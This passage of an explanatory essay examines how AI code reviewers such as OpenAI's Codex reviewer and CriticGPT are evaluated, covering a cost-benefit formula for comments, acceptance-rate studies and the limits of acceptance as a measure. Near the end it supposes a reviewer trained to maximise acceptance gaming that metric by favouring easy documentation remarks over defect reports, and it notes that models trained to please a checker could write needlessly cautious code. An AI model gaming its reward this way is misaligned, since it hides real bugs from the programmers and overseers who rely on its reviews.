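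Trębacz and colleagues found that GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could do both. Training it for code review improved the results further. In OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), experienced engineers judged review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. They found that comments by the trained version, GPT-5-Codex, were less likely to be incorrect or unimportant than those by ordinary GPT-5. Ordinary GPT-5 also found many high-impact problems, but it raised many false alarms. It had a default prompt and saw only the pull request, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training.

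The engineers could also misjudge comments. In a talk about the project, Trębacz said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to assess a comment on code they don't maintain. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and realised it was right only after investigating for an hour. Raters who compare critiques of unfamiliar code rarely have an hour for one comment, so they may mark down the correct comments that are hardest to verify.

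### When a comment is worth reading

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to post the comments with the highest expected value, which they define as

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{check}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

$C_{\text{saved}}$ is how much a correct comment saves, $C_{\text{check}}$ is the effort of checking a comment, and $C_{\text{false alarm}}$ is the damage an incorrect comment does. The reader spends the checking effort whether or not the comment is correct.

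Take two comments that are each 80% likely to be correct. Both take 5 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 20. One reports a bug that would cost an hour to deal with later, and the other is a remark about style that would save 2 minutes:

$$\text{Bug:}\quad 0.8 \times 60 - 5 - 0.2 \times 20 = 39 \text{ minutes}$$

$$\text{Style:}\quad 0.8 \times 2 - 5 - 0.2 \times 20 = -7.4 \text{ minutes}$$

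The style remark would not be worth making even if it were certainly correct, because the programmer would spend 5 minutes on it to save 2. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth pointing out.

The formula also shows how sure the reviewer should be before it comments. The value is positive when

$$P(\text{correct}) > \frac{C_{\text{check}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{saved}} + C_{\text{false alarm}}}$$

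With the same 5 and 20 minutes as before, the thresholds are:

| Time that a correct comment saves | Chance of being correct that makes it worth posting |
|---|---|
| 2 minutes | Never worth posting |
| 10 minutes | 83% |
| 1 hour | 31% |
| 10 hours | 4% |

A good reviewer should therefore report a possible disaster on a weak suspicion, but a small problem only when it is nearly sure. Overall precision can't distinguish such a reviewer from one that is equally cautious about everything.

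The time needed to check a comment matters just as much. If the comment about the one-hour bug took an hour to check, as some did for Trębacz, its value would fall from 39 minutes to −16 minutes. A comment that explains how to reproduce the bug can be worth far more than an equally correct one that doesn't. The CriticGPT form had no item for how long a claim takes to check or how much damage the bug would do.

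Trębacz and colleagues don't publish values for the terms in their formula. They describe their balance between precision and recall as "an opinionated guess". Teams can change it with written instructions to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between.

### Critics for training and critics for people

Trębacz and colleagues argue that a checker used to train a model should strike a different balance between catching mistakes and avoiding false alarms than a reviewer built for people. When OpenAI trains models to write code, its automated checks prioritise catching as many mistakes as possible, and some oversensitivity is acceptable. These checks can also use extra information about the task, whereas a reviewer for people often has to infer what the programmer intended. People will also stop using a reviewer that wastes their time.

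During training, no person spends time checking comments. If catching a bug is then worth 10 units and a false alarm loses 1, the same formula gives a threshold of $1/11$, or about 9%, compared with 31% for the programmer with the one-hour bug. A critic that gives a problem a 20% probability should therefore report it during training but not in a review for that programmer.

A single reward learned from raters can't teach a critic both, because it applies the raters' trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms to every use. Developers could collect separate ratings for each purpose, with instructions that tell raters who or what will read the critique. Adjusting one critic afterwards would be cheaper, as OpenAI does with written instructions and did with CriticGPT's length bonus, but that may not make the critic report the kinds of error it has learned to leave out.

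CriticGPT was intended to help a person rate ChatGPT's code, and those ratings then helped to train ChatGPT. False alarms would waste the person's time, and a missed bug could lead to a rating that trained ChatGPT to repeat it.

Another risk of using one checker for both purposes is that a model trained to please it may write overly cautious or stylised code that frustrates users. For these reasons, OpenAI treats the human-facing reviewer as a separate training task. Trębacz and colleagues report no experiment comparing this with using a single checker, so their case rests on this reasoning and their experience.

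### How often programmers act on comments

At OpenAI, authors respond to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments by changing their code. More than 80% of the reactions people leave on comments are positive, though people who choose to react may not be typical.

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex generated entirely, and 46% of those comments lead to a code change, compared with 53% of its comments on pull requests by people. Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both, but acknowledge that the two sets may differ. The lower figure could mean that the comments are worse, but people may also be more willing to abandon code that took them little effort.

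Three studies from 2026 measured acceptance in open-source projects. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, examined 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, studied replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review tool. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, traced what happened to 88,011 pieces of replacement code that AI reviewers had suggested. Their acceptance rates vary widely, largely because they measured different things:

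| Reviewer | What counts as acceptance | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, within the company | The author addresses the comment with a code change | 52.7% |
| GitHub Copilot | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 72.9% |
| Cursor | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 67.2% |
| Codex, in open-source projects | Somebody marks the discussion as resolved | 54.8% |
| CodeRabbit | The comment leads to a code change or a new ticket (only comments with replies) | 36.4% |
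| Various AI reviewers | Code close to the suggested replacement stays in the project | 16.6% |

The CodeRabbit figure is the least certain, because only 9% of its comments in the selected projects received a reply. The true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 3%, if programmers accepted none of the comments they didn't reply to, to 94%, if they accepted all of them.

Programmers used the proposed code in 16.6% of AI suggestions, compared with the 56.5% that Zhong and colleagues found for suggestions by people. This is a stricter test than whether the criticism was right. Among a sample of rejected AI suggestions that had received a response, 28.7% were incorrect, and in another 24.0% the programmer had applied a different fix. In many of the cases with a different fix, the AI reviewer had presumably found a real problem.

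Cynthia and colleagues call marking a discussion as resolved an "imperfect proxy" for the comment's usefulness. A person can close a discussion without fixing anything, or accept a comment without marking it as resolved. When Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions, they found that programmers had accepted the comment in 114 of them (24%).

#### Which comments programmers accept

In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the strongest predictor of whether programmers accepted a comment was a fix they could apply directly. Programmers acted on 75.5% of comments that included one and 64.6% of those that didn't. For `make_rows`, such a fix would replace the second line with `return [[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates a new list for each row. A ready-made fix saves work, but reviewers may offer one mostly when the problem is simple, so the fix itself may not explain the whole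 difference.

Clarity, relevance and conciseness made little difference to whether a comment was accepted, at least as another language model scored them. Longer comments were accepted slightly less often, especially when they were about functional defects. Together, the measured features predicted acceptance poorly. Given one accepted and one unaccepted comment, the statistical model ranked the accepted one higher only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Acceptance probably depends a lot on the project and on how people there use the tool.

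The seriousness of a comment also seems to have surprisingly little effect on whether programmers act on it. Cynthia and colleagues found that programmers acted on 67% of comments about functional defects and 74% of those about maintainability, such as naming and documentation. Zhong and colleagues found almost no difference between suggestions for defects (16.7%) and for improvements (16.8%). Lin and colleagues found that programmers rejected about 56% of both functional and maintainability comments, but for different reasons. They rejected 35.8% of functional comments as invalid, compared with 25.1% of maintainability comments, which they more often rejected because the advice didn't fit their coding practices.

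One explanation is that a claim about a defect is easier to get wrong, since it depends on what the program does. A remark about a missing comment is usually true and takes a minute to act on. Both count equally when accepted, although a correct report of a serious bug would score far higher under the value formula.

Developers can use acceptance of a reviewer's remarks as training data. Trębacz suggested in her talk that signals from deployment could help train future reward models, but warned against favouring what is easy to measure over the worst cases. A reviewer trained only to maximise acceptance could succeed by making more remarks about documentation and fewer about defects.

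Lin and colleagues tested a related use of these data, a filter that predicts which comments programmers will reject. Small language models trained on past responses reached an F1 score of up to 76%. If that score covers only the rejected class, the gain is modest, because programmers rejected 56.3% of comments and a filter that always predicted rejection would score 72%. A filter trained on past responses would also learn to suppress warnings that programmers had wrongly dismissed.

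### What acceptance cannot show

A bug that the reviewer misses produces no comment, so it can't lower the acceptance rate. A reviewer that reported only the most obvious bug in each pull request could have a high acceptance rate and still miss most bugs. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of code review practice, lists missed important issues first among the challenges with AI comments.

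Trębacz and colleagues tried to measure how many problems the new reviewer misses by testing it on problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious ones, even with far less computation than it took to write the code. It found more of the known problems in human-written code than in code by Codex. But the test contains only problems that had already been found, much like CriticGPT's set of detected bugs, and it can't show whether any new problems the reviewer reports are real.

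Misses are a particular concern when Codex reviews its own code, because the same underlying model writes the code and may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Similar acceptance rates for human and Codex code can't rule this out. Bugs that surface later would be better evidence. Trębacz and colleagues say they have seen fewer merged pull requests that need follow-up fixes, but they give no figures, and improvements in the coding model could have had the same effect.

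Acceptance also doesn't prove that the programmer fixed the problem. Someone might respond to a comment on `make_rows` by changing the second line to `return list([[]] * n)`, which copies the outer list but leaves every entry as the same inner list. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) tested a crude rule that treats a problem as resolved once the commented line has changed. In artificial histories of small Python programs, the rule was wrong in 72.9% of the cases where the problem was still there. The figure is weak evidence about real projects, because Alenezi constructed the histories to include partial repairs and bugs that return.

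Programmers may also accept a comment because they trust the reviewer, or because complying is quicker than arguing. Trębacz said that people at OpenAI had already begun to rely on the reviewer for verification, and some could take its approval to mean that code is safe to deploy. The same trust could lead them to make unnecessary changes.

The evidence for such deference is indirect. In the unresolved discussions that Cynthia and colleagues read, a project's most active developers defended the existing code as intentional in 29% of cases and accepted the comment in 19%. Less active developers defended the code in 17% of cases and accepted the comment in 32%. They may know too little about the project to recognise bad advice, but they may also have received different comments.

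Zhong and colleagues found that the AI suggestions programmers adopted increased the length and complexity of code more than human suggestions did. An adopted AI suggestion added 0.24 lines on average, compared with 0.09 for a human one. The extra lines may be needless, but they may also reflect that 38% of the AI suggestions concerned defects, compared with 2% of the human ones, and fixing a defect often means adding a check.

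A team could measure deference more directly by asking people who know the code to re-examine a random sample of accepted comments. To estimate how often the reviewer misses bugs, the team could plant known ones in test pull requests, as CriticGPT's raters did in ChatGPT's answers.
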